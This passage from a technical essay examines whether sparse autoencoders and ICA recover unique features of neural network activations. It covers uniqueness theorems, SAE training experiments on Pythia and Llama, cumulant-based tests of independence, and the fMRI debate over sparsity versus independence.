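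With 40 columns active on each of 512 million tokens, the average column is active on 5 million of them. If the activations really are sparse mixtures, that should be plenty for estimating a direction. So the Pythia dictionary may still be unique, even though no realistic amount of text would let us prove it with this theorem.

The theorem also requires every error to be below the limit, while SAE training minimises the average error. An SAE with a low average error could still have errors far above the limit on unusual tokens.

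### Why the dictionary needs a maximum size

Without a cap on the number of columns, no sparse description would be unique, because a dictionary with one column for every data point reproduces all the data exactly with k = 1.

Garfinkle and Hillar allow the rival to have a few more columns than the original. In the ring arrangement, each extra column reduces the number of original columns that the rival must contain by k − 1. With 4,096 original columns and k = 40, a rival with 4,097 columns must contain at least 4,057 of the originals (up to the permitted error). A rival with 4,196 has to contain only 196, and one with 4,202 is not guaranteed to contain any.

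The cap matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Researchers choose the number of columns to suit their budget and purpose. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 columns on Pythia-160M, eight times as many as Nelson and colleagues used. Even a perfect certificate for 4,096 columns wouldn't rule out an equally sparse and more accurate description with 32,768.

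### Needing less data by assuming more about the codes

Restricting the codes removes the need for astronomical sample sizes. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves a uniqueness theorem that requires at least as many data points as features, but not combinatorially many. The theorem also removes the cap on the size of a rival dictionary, which must either match the original features or split them into finer ones that add up to roughly the same directions.

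The theorem requires that codes be non-negative, that each have a small, fixed number of active features, that features be reasonably strong when active, and that their directions be nearly orthogonal. It also limits how often features occur together. Of the data points where one feature is active, the share where any given other feature is also active must be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In tests on synthetic data with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the share approached this threshold.

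For 4,096 features, 1/√n is 1.6%. If 40 features were active on each token and combined at random, a given feature would be present on 0.95% of the tokens where another was active, which is not "much smaller" than 1.6%. Features of language presumably don't combine at random. For example, a feature for French verb endings would occur almost entirely in text where a feature for French was also active.

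An analyst can measure co-occurrence in their own SAE's codes. But the theorem also requires rival descriptions to meet its conditions, so it establishes uniqueness only among descriptions that meet all of them. It doesn't cover a rival whose features often occur together, however well that rival fits. Hillar and Sommer, by contrast, require rivals only to be k-sparse and no larger than the original.

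*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* assumes more. Its uniqueness theorem concerns the average loss over the whole data distribution, so sample size isn't a factor. The theorem applies when the SAE has exactly as many columns as there are true features, and when the features are independent and so rare that almost every activation contains at most one. With 4,096 features, each would have to be active on far fewer than one token in 4,096, but if 40 are active per token on average, the average feature is active on about one token in 100.

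The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2n non-zero vectors in n-dimensional space can satisfy this, so a layer with 768 dimensions could hold no more than 1,536 such features.

Assumptions like these may be reasonable, but they are claims about the sources, and a certificate was appealing because it would require no such claims. An analyst who relies on these assumptions also needs evidence for them.

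### A condition that researchers can measure

Nelson and colleagues start from the restricted isometry property, a stronger version of the spark condition that Candès and others introduced for recovering sparse signals. A dictionary D with columns of length 1 has the property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. In other words, any small set of columns is nearly orthogonal. Checking every such set is impossible in practice, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations that occur. Their approximate version takes the supports of any two activations in the data, combines them, and requires the inequality to hold for codes on the combined support.

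Their theorem compares two SAEs that both satisfy this condition. It also assumes that supports overlap in enough different ways to isolate each column, and that the codes on each support vary enough. If both SAEs have a small enough error on every activation, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the difference shrinks to zero as the error does. Nelson and colleagues later translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In doing so, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

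The proof still uses the pigeonhole argument. Because the theorem assumes unlimited data, the argument now makes the permitted error very small. For 4,096 columns and k = 40, the constants in the proof allow an error of less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ times the length of the longest activation. Like the sample sizes, this is a worst-case figure, and agreement may well occur at much larger errors. Nelson and colleagues did measure agreement between real SAEs, but their theorem doesn't guarantee it.

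The theorem is about statistical identifiability, meaning agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues regard this as a prerequisite for structural identifiability, since if two runs return different dictionaries, at most one can be the dictionary that produced the data. But runs can agree and still be wrong. PCA returns the same orthogonal directions every time, even when the data was mixed from sources whose directions aren't orthogonal. So Nelson and colleagues don't claim that an SAE satisfying their condition has recovered the process behind the data.

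They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Their example includes four dictionary columns in one plane. Any point in that plane can be written as a mixture of the first two columns or of the other two, so two encoders could share the dictionary and reconstruct every activation equally well while activating different features. They therefore measure agreement between codes as well as between dictionaries.

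### What happens when researchers train twice

Nelson and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE, all with 4,096 columns and k = 40. Plain TopK allows only positive codes. AbsTopK keeps the 40 largest entries by absolute value, so it also allows negative ones. The third, iSAE, adds a penalty that pushes the columns towards satisfying the approximate isometry condition. The fourth, iSAE-ME, also replaces the usual encoder with one that refines its codes over five steps.

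They trained each kind several times with different random seeds, both on activations from Pythia-160M and on synthetic data. The synthetic data were exact, noiseless 40-sparse mixtures of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. To compare two runs, they paired the dictionaries' columns as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical dictionaries.

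| SAE | Synthetic data: error | Synthetic data: similarity between runs | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME's results almost exactly matched the theory for a unique sparse description, and its supports were nearly identical across runs. On Pythia, it had the lowest error of the four methods but also the lowest agreement between runs. Only about 22 of the 40 columns active on a token had a counterpart active in the other run.

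Instability alone can't show that Pythia's activations aren't sparse mixtures, because it can also appear when the sparse model is true. One method was stable on data constructed to be sparse mixtures and unstable on Pythia, which seems to count against the model. But the plain TopK SAE was much less stable on the constructed data than on Pythia.

The TopK SAE reached a similarity of only 0.606 because it had half as many columns as it needed. The synthetic codes contain negative values, so a TopK SAE needs two columns for each line, one for each direction. Allowing negative codes raised the similarity to 0.935.

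A second synthetic test is harder to dismiss. When Nelson and colleagues drew the true directions in clusters, so that some were close together, iSAE-ME's similarity fell to 0.932 and its error rose to 0.040. Real features could easily be more clustered than that, and they might also vary in frequency and come with noise. Nobody knows how stable iSAE-ME would be on a realistic sparse mixture, so its 0.797 on Pythia is only weak evidence against the sparse generative model.

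Nelson and colleagues mainly blame optimisation. They argue that iSAE-ME's encoder must be expressive enough, since iSAE-ME reached the lowest error on Pythia, and that the remaining obstacle is that training doesn't reliably arrive at the same solution. They also allow that their SAEs may be too small to represent the activations adequately.

The same results would follow if there were no single best solution. An SAE with twelve columns can divide the time-of-year circle into months starting on any day, with the same error each time, so two seeds would usually return different columns, and better optimisation wouldn't make them agree. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could check whether agreement rises towards 1 as training brings the error closer to the best achievable. If many runs reach the same low error with different dictionaries, that would suggest the description isn't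 unique.

In any case, the errors on Pythia are too large for the theorems to apply. Nelson and colleagues scaled each activation to length 1, so a mean squared error of 0.148 means the typical reconstruction misses by 38% of the activation's length. Whether the model is true, which is a separate question from uniqueness, depends partly on what the reconstruction leaves out.

Paulo and Belrose measured agreement on a larger scale. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 columns, on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, 30% were shared for SAEs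 with about 131,000 columns. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were readable, so a readable feature can still depend on the seed. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automated test scored that description 0.865 out of 1, yet the feature's closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

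Agreement between seeds varied considerably with the choice of SAE. It rose with longer training, as one would expect if optimisation were part of the problem, and fell with more columns and larger k. SAEs trained with the ℓ₁ penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ℓ₁ SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function's many local optima. They also suggest that if a network has nonlinear features, different seeds may find different linear approximations of them.

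They conclude that SAE features are best seen as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Their results rule out treating any one of these SAEs as the unique sparse description of its layer, but such a description could still exist if none of the runs found it.

### What a certificate would leave open

Suppose a better theorem had achievable requirements and some SAE's dictionary met them. We would then know that no other dictionary within the size limit describes the activations as sparsely and accurately, but not whether the network uses this dictionary.

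Four points are enough to show this: (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). ICA and sparse coding describe them differently. By the k = 1 proof, the only two-column dictionary that gives them exact 1-sparse codes is the one with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Suppose the next layer has two units, one active when x₁ + x₂ is positive and the other when x₁ − x₂ is positive. Together they identify which of the four points occurred. Each unit depends on a diagonal coordinate, so neither picks out a column of the certified dictionary. If we replaced them with units that depend on x₁ and x₂ separately, the network would use the certified columns, but the points and the proof would not change.

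## Can independence be tested before any features are extracted?

Unlike the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes, ICA requires the sources to be independent. Independence restricts what the data can look like, and some of these restrictions concern quantities that rotating the data doesn't change, such as the length of each activation. An analyst can check these without choosing any directions, so a favourable result can't be an artefact of searching for directions that look independent.

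### Data with heavy tails and no sources

To generate one data point in 100 dimensions, draw a vector g of 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers, draw a single number v that equals 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, and set

x = √v · g

The average of v is 1, so x has variance 1 in every direction. The average of v² is 1.64, so the average fourth power in any direction is 3 × 1.64 = 4.92, and the excess kurtosis is 1.92. Rotating g doesn't change its distribution, so the same is true of x, and x therefore has an elliptical distribution. Researchers have proposed distributions of this kind for natural images.

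No rotation makes the coordinates of this data independent, as with the two-dimensional data whose variance was either 0.5 or 1.5. The average of y₁²y₂² is 1.64 for any two perpendicular coordinates, but it would be 1 if they were independent. Someone who measured only the kurtosis of a few directions might still suspect independent heavy-tailed sources, such as the Laplace variables that ICA can separate.

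The squared lengths of the data points are also distributed differently. If the data came from 100 independent sources with a kurtosis of 1.92, the squared length would be a sum of 100 independent terms, each with variance 4.92 − 1 = 3.92. Its variance would be 392, and most squared lengths would fall within 40 of the mean of 100. In the elliptical data, v scales all 100 coordinates together, so about half the squared lengths are near 20 and the other half near 180. Their variance is 1.64 × 100 × 102 − 100² = 6,728.

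This comparison assumes that we know the kurtosis of the sources. For n independent sources and whitened data, the variance of the squared length is 2n plus the sum of the sources' kurtoses. A hundred sources, each with a kurtosis of 65.28, would therefore also give 6,728. That value is plausible for a sparse source. For example, a variable that is zero 95.6% of the time and Gaussian otherwise has about that kurtosis. Averaged over all directions, the kurtosis of data from those sources would also match the elliptical data's 1.92. But it would rise to 65.28 along the source directions and be much lower elsewhere, while the elliptical data have the same kurtosis in every direction.

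### An identity that holds in every basis

We can detect that unevenness without finding the peaks. For whitened data with mean zero, define

T_ijkl = E[x_i x_j x_k x_l] − δ_ij δ_kl − δ_ik δ_jl − δ_il δ_jk

where E is the average over data points and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. This array is the fourth-order cumulant tensor. Its entry T_iiii is the excess kurtosis of coordinate i, and T_iijj, for two different coordinates, is the average of x_i²x_j² minus 1. For Gaussian data, every entry is zero.

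Independent sources give the tensor a simple form. As Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models*, point out, the cumulants of independent variables are zero unless all the indices match, so each source contributes a separate term:

T_ijkl = Σ_r κ_r a_ir a_jr a_kr a_lr

Here κ_r is the excess kurtosis of source r, and a_r is its column of the mixing matrix of the whitened data. Now sum T over its last two indices to get a matrix, M_ij = Σ_k T_ijkk. Squaring all the entries of each array and adding them up gives

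‖T‖² = Σ_r Σ_s κ_r κ_s (a_r · a_s)⁴

‖M‖² = Σ_r Σ_s κ_r κ_s ‖a_r‖² ‖a_s‖² (a_r · a_s)²

With as many sources as dimensions, whitening makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1. All terms with r ≠ s vanish, and

‖T‖² = ‖M‖² = Σ_r κ_r²

Rotating the data changes the individual entries of T and M but not their totals. For two Laplace sources, both totals are 18, whether we compute them along the source axes or at 45 degrees.

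The identity fails by a wide margin in the elliptical data, where ‖M‖² is (n + 2)/3 times ‖T‖², or 34 times ‖T‖² in 100 dimensions.

| | 100 independent sources, kurtosis 1.92 | 100 independent sources, kurtosis 65.28 | Elliptical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of squared length | 392 | 6,728 | 6,728 |
| Kurtosis averaged over all directions | 0.06 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| ‖T‖² | 369 | 426,148 | 12,534 |
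| ‖M‖² | 369 | 426,148 | 426,148 |

The identity is necessary for independence but not sufficient. Some dependent data satisfy it by coincidence, because dependence can raise the ratio of the two totals above 1 or lower it below 1. Gaussian data satisfy it trivially, because both sides are zero.

### When there are more sources than dimensions

With more sources than dimensions, the columns can't all be perpendicular, so the identity fails even if the sources are independent. For 4,096 equally strong independent sources with random directions in 768 dimensions, the formulas above give a ratio ‖M‖²/‖T‖² of about 5.2, close to the number of sources per dimension. For elliptical data in 768 dimensions, the ratio would be about 257. A ratio of 5 would therefore be consistent with superposition, but a ratio of 200 would be hard to explain with 4,096 similar sources.

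An overcomplete model still restricts the data severely. The order of T's indices doesn't matter, so T has about 1.46 × 10¹⁰ distinct entries in 768 dimensions. Each source supplies 768 adjustable numbers, which set its direction and strength. A model with 4,096 sources therefore has about 3 million adjustable numbers to fit nearly 15 billion entries, and most tensors of that size can't be described this way. The two counts would match only with about 19 million sources.

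Schkoda and Drton prove an exact restriction of this kind. We can rearrange T into a matrix with a row for each pair (i, j) and a column for each pair (k, l). In 768 dimensions there are 295,296 such pairs. Each independent source adds a matrix of rank 1, so the rank can't exceed the number of sources. If there are 4,096 sources, at most 4,096 of the matrix's 295,296 singular values can be nonzero.

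The elliptical data also violate this restriction, because their matrix has full rank. The rank is 5,050 in the 100-dimensional example, so even an overcomplete ICA model would need at least 5,050 sources to reproduce the fourth-order cumulants.

Independent Gaussian noise doesn't change the rank limit, because it adds nothing to cumulants above the second order. The identity is less robust to noise, since whitening noisy data generally doesn't make the source directions perpendicular.

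### Why these quantities are hard to estimate

All of this describes the true distribution, but an analyst has only a sample. Estimating every entry of T, squaring the estimates and adding them up would also add up the squared sampling error in all 768⁴ entries. If the activations were close to Gaussian, that error would contribute about 350,000 to the total with a million tokens, whereas the true total for 768 independent sources of kurtosis 1.92 would be 2,831.

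Comparing pairs of data points avoids this bias. If x and y are two independent draws of whitened data, then

‖T‖² = E[(x · y)⁴] − 6 E‖x‖⁴ + 3n(n + 2)

‖M‖² = E[‖x‖²‖y‖²(x · y)²] − 2(n + 2) E‖x‖⁴ + n(n + 2)²

The analyst doesn't have to store a tensor, and the formulas contain only lengths and inner products, which rotation doesn't change. But the result is a small difference between large numbers. For the 100 sources with kurtosis 1.92, it is 32,121 − 62,352 + 30,600 = 369, so a 1% error in the first term would change the result by about 87%.

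Fourth powers also weight outliers heavily, so a few very long activations could dominate the estimate. Whitening adds errors too, particularly in directions where the activations barely vary and have to be stretched a lot. Finally, the formula requires independent draws, and tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so an analyst would have to sample tokens from different texts or correct for the dependence.

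Third-order cumulants would be easier to estimate, but they are zero for any distribution that is symmetric about its mean. The elliptical data would therefore pass any test that used only second and third moments.

### Tests that fit ICA first

Statisticians have published several tests of the ICA model. Two of them begin by extracting components, which seems circular. *Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance* (Matteson and Tsay, 2013) acknowledges that checking an assumption about the sources requires estimating them, and that the estimates are reliable only if the assumption is true.

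They avoid this by placing their assumptions on the observed data, without assuming that independent components exist. Their estimator looks for the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible, whether or not full independence is achievable. They measure dependence with distance covariance, which compares how far apart data points are in one component with how far apart they are in the others. Distance covariance is zero only if the components are independent.

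The estimated components will show some dependence even if the model is true, because the sample is finite and the rotation is slightly wrong. To find out how much to expect, Matteson and Tsay:

1. shuffle each estimated component separately across the data points, which destroys any dependence between components;
2. mix the shuffled components again with the estimated mixing matrix;
3. run the whole ICA procedure on the result and measure the remaining dependence;
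4. repeat this many times and compare the original data with the results.

The shuffled data go through the same search as the real data, so the search gives the real data no advantage. With enough samples, the elliptical data could fail this test because no rotation removes their dependence.

Matteson and Tsay apply the test to four variables for 100 American cities: population, population density, percentage of nonwhite residents and crime rate. The test rejects independence for both the original variables and their principal components, with p-values near zero. It doesn't reject independence for the ICA components, where the p-value is about 0.37. Matteson and Tsay conclude that independent components exist for these data, but this is too strong, because 100 cities might be too few to reveal any remaining dependence. They don't report how often the test would detect a plausible departure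 from independence at this sample size.

Hallin, Meintanis and Nordhausen (2024), in *Consistent Distribution-Free Affine-Invariant Tests for the Validity of Independent Component Models*, criticise the earlier test because its result depends on the arbitrary order of the components. Their replacement also fits ICA first. It then compares the joint characteristic function of the components (an average of complex exponentials that completely determines a distribution) with the product of their individual characteristic functions. The two are equal exactly when the components are independent. Hallin et al. prove that with enough data the test rejects any fixed departure from the model, provided the estimated mixing matrix converges as the sample grows.

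Their simulations are in three dimensions and include a family of round t distributions, which are elliptical with heavy tails. The tests reject these distributions often when the tails are heavy and less often as the distributions approach a Gaussian. The tests correctly accept the Gaussian itself, because its coordinates are independent in every rotation.

The test's false rejection rate depends heavily on the ICA method. When the model was true and the test should have rejected it 5% of the time, one version using FOBI rejected it 14% of the time with 500 data points and 9% with 4,000. With FastICA, a more widely used method, the figures were 6% and 5%. Hallin and colleagues warn that proper estimation needs thousands of data points. The rotation has three unknown angles in three dimensions and 294,528 in 768 dimensions.

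They also tested recordings from eight sensors on a pregnant woman's skin, a standard ICA example in which the aim is to isolate the fetal heartbeat. ICA returned eight components, as it would have whether or not they were all independent. They fitted a time-series model to each component to remove the dependence between successive moments, then tested the components for independence. The test rejected independence with a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with the 500 resampled data sets they used. They suggest that this may be because the mother's heartbeat is present in several components. When they tested only the components that experts had identified as unrelated muscle activity, the test did not reject independence, with p-values of 0.992 and 0.936.

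### Tests that use only moments

Schkoda and Drton's test does not estimate the components. They designed it for causal models in which each variable is a linear function of the others plus independent noise, but those models can be rewritten as x = As, with extra sources representing unobserved causes.

Their basic version is easiest to see with two variables and two sources. Write c₁₂ for the average of x₁x₂, c₁₁₂ for the average of x₁²x₂, and so on, and form the table

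| | | |
|---|---|---|
| c₁₁ | c₁₂ | c₂₂ |
| c₁₁₁ | c₁₁₂ | c₁₂₂ |
| c₁₁₂ | c₁₂₂ | c₂₂₂ |

Each source r contributes a multiple of (a₁r², a₁r a₂r, a₂r²) to every row. With two sources, the three rows are all combinations of the same two vectors, so the determinant must be zero. With n sources in n dimensions, the corresponding table has n + 1 rows and rank at most n. The rank never drops exactly in a sample, so the test is whether the smallest singular values are larger than sampling error would explain.

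This version of the test relies on third moments, so it can't detect the elliptical counterexample. Schkoda and Drton simulated skewed sources, which suit a test based on third moments. When they allow for unobserved causes, they add cumulants of the fourth order or higher, and elliptical data can then fail the test.

Avoiding the fit saves a lot of time. In four dimensions, the rank test took a tenth of a second, compared with 31 minutes for Matteson and Tsay's test. But the rank test's running time rises steeply with dimension, reaching 13 minutes in 20 dimensions. Schkoda and Drton suggest it would be usable with about 30 variables.

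Liu, Wang and Lopes (2026), in *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Independent Component Models in High Dimensions*, note that none of the examples in these earlier papers went beyond 20 dimensions. Their own test works when there are more dimensions than data points, in which case it is impossible to whiten with the sample covariance. They assume that the sources all have the same distribution, and that the mixing matrix is R, the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix C. Then

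(var‖x‖² − 2‖C‖²) / Σ_j C_jj² = (E[Σ_j x_j⁴] − 3 Σ_j C_jj²) / Σ_ij R_ij⁴

because each side equals the excess kurtosis of the sources. The left side gets it from the variation in squared length and the right side from the fourth powers of individual coordinates. For the 100-dimensional elliptical data, the left side is 65.28 and the right side is 1.92.

The test estimates the two sides from separate halves of the data and divides the difference by its estimated standard deviation. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model is true, the distribution of this ratio approaches a standard Gaussian as the number of dimensions and the sample size grow in proportion. The proof assumes that the sources have finite moments of order slightly above eight, and it limits how far the covariance matrix can be from the identity. In simulations with 400 data points and 100, 400 or 600 dimensions, the test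 rejected true models between 3.2% and 6.8% of the time, against a target of 5%. These simulations included a covariance matrix that violates the theorem's conditions.

To measure power, they mixed Gaussian data with varying amounts of elliptical data. These are some of their results with the identity as covariance matrix:

| Elliptical part | Its share of the variance | Rejected, 100 dimensions | Rejected, 600 dimensions |
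|---|---|---|---|
| Squared lengths vary half as much as for a Gaussian | 36% | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| | 60% | 44.8% | 52.2% |
| | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared lengths vary much more than for a Gaussian | 9% | 20.3% | 12.0% |
| | 15% | 67.7% | 49.7% |
| | 24% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

The 96% row shows how informative the lengths are. In 100 dimensions, the excess kurtosis in any one direction is about −0.03, roughly a tenth of its sampling error when it is estimated from 400 points. The squared length adds up the dependence between all the coordinates, and the test detected that dependence in every trial.

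Liu and colleagues also tested gene-expression data from four human tissues, each with 244 to 272 samples. They drew random subsets of 10 to 300 genes. With 10 genes, the median p-value was between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the tissue. With about 70 genes or more, it was close to zero. Removing the largest principal components raised the p-values, but they still approached zero for large subsets.

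The rejected model is much narrower than ICA, so these rejections don't show that ICA is wrong for gene expression. Suppose 100 independent sources with a kurtosis of 1.92 generate whitened data through a random rotation. ICA's assumptions hold exactly, but the left side of the constraint is 1.92 and the right side is about 0.06, so the test would reject the constraint if the sample were large enough.

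This limitation is severe for a neural network because, after symmetric whitening, the sources would have to lie along the coordinate axes, one for each neuron. That contradicts the view that features are directions spread across many neurons. The rotation-free identity avoids this problem, and the rank limit also allows more sources than dimensions, but neither is part of Liu and colleagues' test. None of the four papers applies its test to neural network activations.

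### What a rejection or a pass would mean

With hundreds of millions of tokens available, an analyst should expect to reject any exact model of language model activations. Hallin and colleagues' consistency theorem implies this for their test, because any fixed departure from the model, however slight, leads to rejection once the sample is large enough. It is more useful to ask how large the departure is and whether it would mislead ICA.

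Some departures from independence are easy to detect but do no harm. Suppose that 768 independent sources with a kurtosis of 1.92 generate whitened activations, and each activation vector is then stretched or shrunk by about 5%, so that v from the earlier example has variance 0.01. The variance of the squared length rises from 3,011 to 8,939, which even a modest sample would reveal. But the stretching multiplies the original kurtosis in each direction by 1.01 and adds 0.03 everywhere. The directions of greatest kurtosis stay the same, so an analyst who searches for them still finds the sources. In the purely elliptical data, by contrast, the shared scale accounts for all of the kurtosis, so no direction has more than any other.

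A pass is stronger evidence for the tested model when data from the alternative would usually fail the test. With the departure in the first row of the power table, data in 600 dimensions would fail 10.5% of the time. A pass has a probability of 0.95 if the tested model is true and 0.895 if that departure is present, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. For the departure in the last row, the ratio would be about 68. A test on activations should therefore be reported with its power against specific alternatives, including elliptical data with the same covariance and the same spread of lengths.

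The analyst would also need to show that the activations are clearly non-Gaussian, since Gaussian data pass all these tests. Even a convincing pass wouldn't show whether the network uses the sources, because the tests examine only the distribution of the activations.

A failure doesn't count against sparse coding in the same way, because sparse codes can be dependent. One example is a distribution in three dimensions that puts probability 1/6 on each of the six points on the coordinate axes at distance √3 from the origin. Every point has an exact 1-sparse code, and no other three-column dictionary gives such codes. The data are already white, with ‖T‖² = 18 and ‖M‖² = 12, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent, and ICA's model is false. None of these four tests checks sparsity on its own, which would require testing whether the data lie close to a limited collection of low-dimensional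 subspaces while allowing any dependence between the codes.

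## What did disputes over brain scans and natural images settle?

Researchers had been using ICA on brain scans for about a decade when Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) challenged the usual explanation for its success in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*. They argued that the two most popular ICA algorithms, InfoMax and FastICA, work because the signals are sparse, and that independence has little to do with it.

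Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in thousands of small volumes called voxels. In the usual version of ICA for fMRI, each voxel is one data point, and its entries are the measurements at successive times. Each source is a map that gives every voxel a value. If two maps are independent, knowing a voxel's value on one doesn't help predict its value on the other. Daubechies and colleagues saw no physical reason to expect such independence in brain activity.

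They first showed that the maps can still be useful. They used scans of people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes, which activate heavily overlapping patterns in the brain. After regrouping the scans by category, they identified the categories in half of the data using ICA maps from the other half. Accuracy was 89% with InfoMax and 82% with FastICA, compared with 96% for an earlier analysis without ICA.

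### Sliding boxes

Daubechies and colleagues simulated two maps on a 100 × 100 voxel grid to separate independence from sparsity. Each map had one rectangular active region, with values centred on 2 inside it and −1 outside. In the main version, the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid, so the maps are independent if the rectangles overlap on exactly 3% of it (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03). Sliding one rectangle changes the overlap without changing the distribution of values on either map.

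If the algorithms relied on independence, they should have done best when the rectangles overlapped by 3%. With one distribution of active values, both algorithms recovered the maps at 3% overlap and with no overlap. With a narrower distribution, both failed at 3% and succeeded with no overlap, although only the 3% case meets ICA's assumptions. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which estimates the source distributions as it runs, did better in the independent case.

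The pattern was less clear when they repeated the simulation 99 times at each overlap. FastICA had its lowest errors when the maps were close to independent, while InfoMax did well only when there was almost no overlap. But with small rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. The size of the active regions mattered much more than whether the maps were independent.

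Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that size also changes the shape of each source's distribution. A source includes both the active region and the background, so its values come from a mixture of two distributions. With medium and large rectangles, this mixture has two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. FastICA, as Daubechies and colleagues used it, looks for kurtosis far from zero, and standard InfoMax assumes a single peak with heavy tails. Both should therefore separate these sources poorly, even if the sources are independent.

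Calhoun and colleagues kept the sources independent and varied only their distributions. They used a new random mixing matrix for each of 100 simulated data sets. They also tried InfoMax with a setting for light-tailed sources, and ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to many kinds of distribution. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and they counted anything below 0.1 as good.

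| Active share of the grid | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax, heavy-tailed setting | InfoMax, light-tailed setting | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 4% and 5% | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.950 | 0.039 |
| Medium: 15% and 20% | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Large: 48% and 50% | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Very large: about 95% | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.976 | 0.015 |

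The third row is the strongest part of the reply. About half the voxels in that row are active, so the maps aren't sparse, yet ICA-EBM has its lowest error on them. ICA therefore doesn't need sparse sources in general.

Calhoun and colleagues put more weight on the last row, where the standard algorithms do best with the least sparse maps. They chose the active region's size to maximise kurtosis, so it covers about 95% of the grid. But ICA first subtracts the mean, which leaves most voxels near zero and makes the inactive 5% the outliers. Calhoun and colleagues also point out that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. This row therefore refutes the claim that the algorithms need few active voxels, but leaves open whether they need few voxels with unusual values.

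Their experiment also left out the dependent maps that the original argument relied on. They accept that ICA can separate some dependent sources and say specialists already knew this.

### Gaussian parts and dependent sources

The two groups also disagreed about a cloud of points in a plane. To generate each point, Daubechies and colleagues chose one of two directions, a or b, at random. They drew the coefficient along the chosen direction from a Gaussian and the coefficient along the other from a Gaussian ten times narrower. InfoMax and FastICA both found a and b. Since ICA can't separate independent Gaussian sources, Daubechies and colleagues concluded that the algorithms must have responded to sparsity.

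Calhoun and colleagues showed that the sources aren't Gaussian. The source along a follows a wide Gaussian for some points and a narrow one for the rest, which gives it heavy tails overall. They measured an excess kurtosis of 3.1 for one source and 3.5 for the other, so ordinary ICA algorithms should be able to find both.

That corrects the argument about Gaussians, but the sources are still strongly dependent, because when one is large the other is usually small. If each direction is equally likely and both sources are rescaled to variance 1, the average product of their squares is 0.04, compared with 1 if they were independent. This dependence even makes the directions easier to find. Halfway between them, the data are exactly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0. Independent sources with the same individual distributions would give 1.44 there, which is closer to the 2.88 along the source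 directions.

Calhoun and colleagues also objected that neither source is sparse, since each is often far from zero. But each *point* has one large coefficient and one small one, so its code is nearly 1-sparse, which is what dictionary learning requires. ICA therefore recovered the right directions from data that violate its assumption but nearly meet that of sparse coding.

### Flashing wedges and real scans

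Daubechies and colleagues tried to repeat the box experiment in real brains. Three volunteers watched flashing checkerboards in two 120-degree wedges of a circular display. Neighbouring points in the display activate neighbouring points in parts of the visual cortex, so the overlap of the wedges roughly determines the overlap of the brain maps. When the wedges overlap by 40 degrees, they are independent within the circle, because each wedge covers a third of the circle and a third of the other wedge. In other sessions the wedges were separate or overlapped more. The researchers also scanned the volunteers with one wedge at a time to obtain the maps that ICA was supposed to recover.

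The researchers ran ICA on the voxels that responded to the full circle, on a larger region, and on the whole brain. If independence were important, accuracy in the first analysis should have peaked at 40 degrees of overlap, but it was at best slightly higher there. Enlarging the region made the maps sparser and less independent, and in most conditions accuracy improved.

This is stronger evidence that independence is unnecessary than that sparsity is the cause. Enlarging the region also changes the distribution of each source, as enlarging the boxes did. A map that equals 1 on a third of the voxels and 0 elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, but if the same active voxels make up only 5% of the region, it is about 15. Standard InfoMax should do better in the second case, whether we call the map "sparse" or "heavy-tailed". The experiment couldn't have separated the explanations much further,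 because it had three volunteers and their results differed considerably in some conditions.

The two groups also disagree about how flexible ICA algorithms perform on real scans. Daubechies and colleagues report that the ones they tried did poorly. Calhoun and colleagues object that Daubechies and colleagues presented no evidence for this, and cite later studies in which flexible algorithms beat both standard algorithms.

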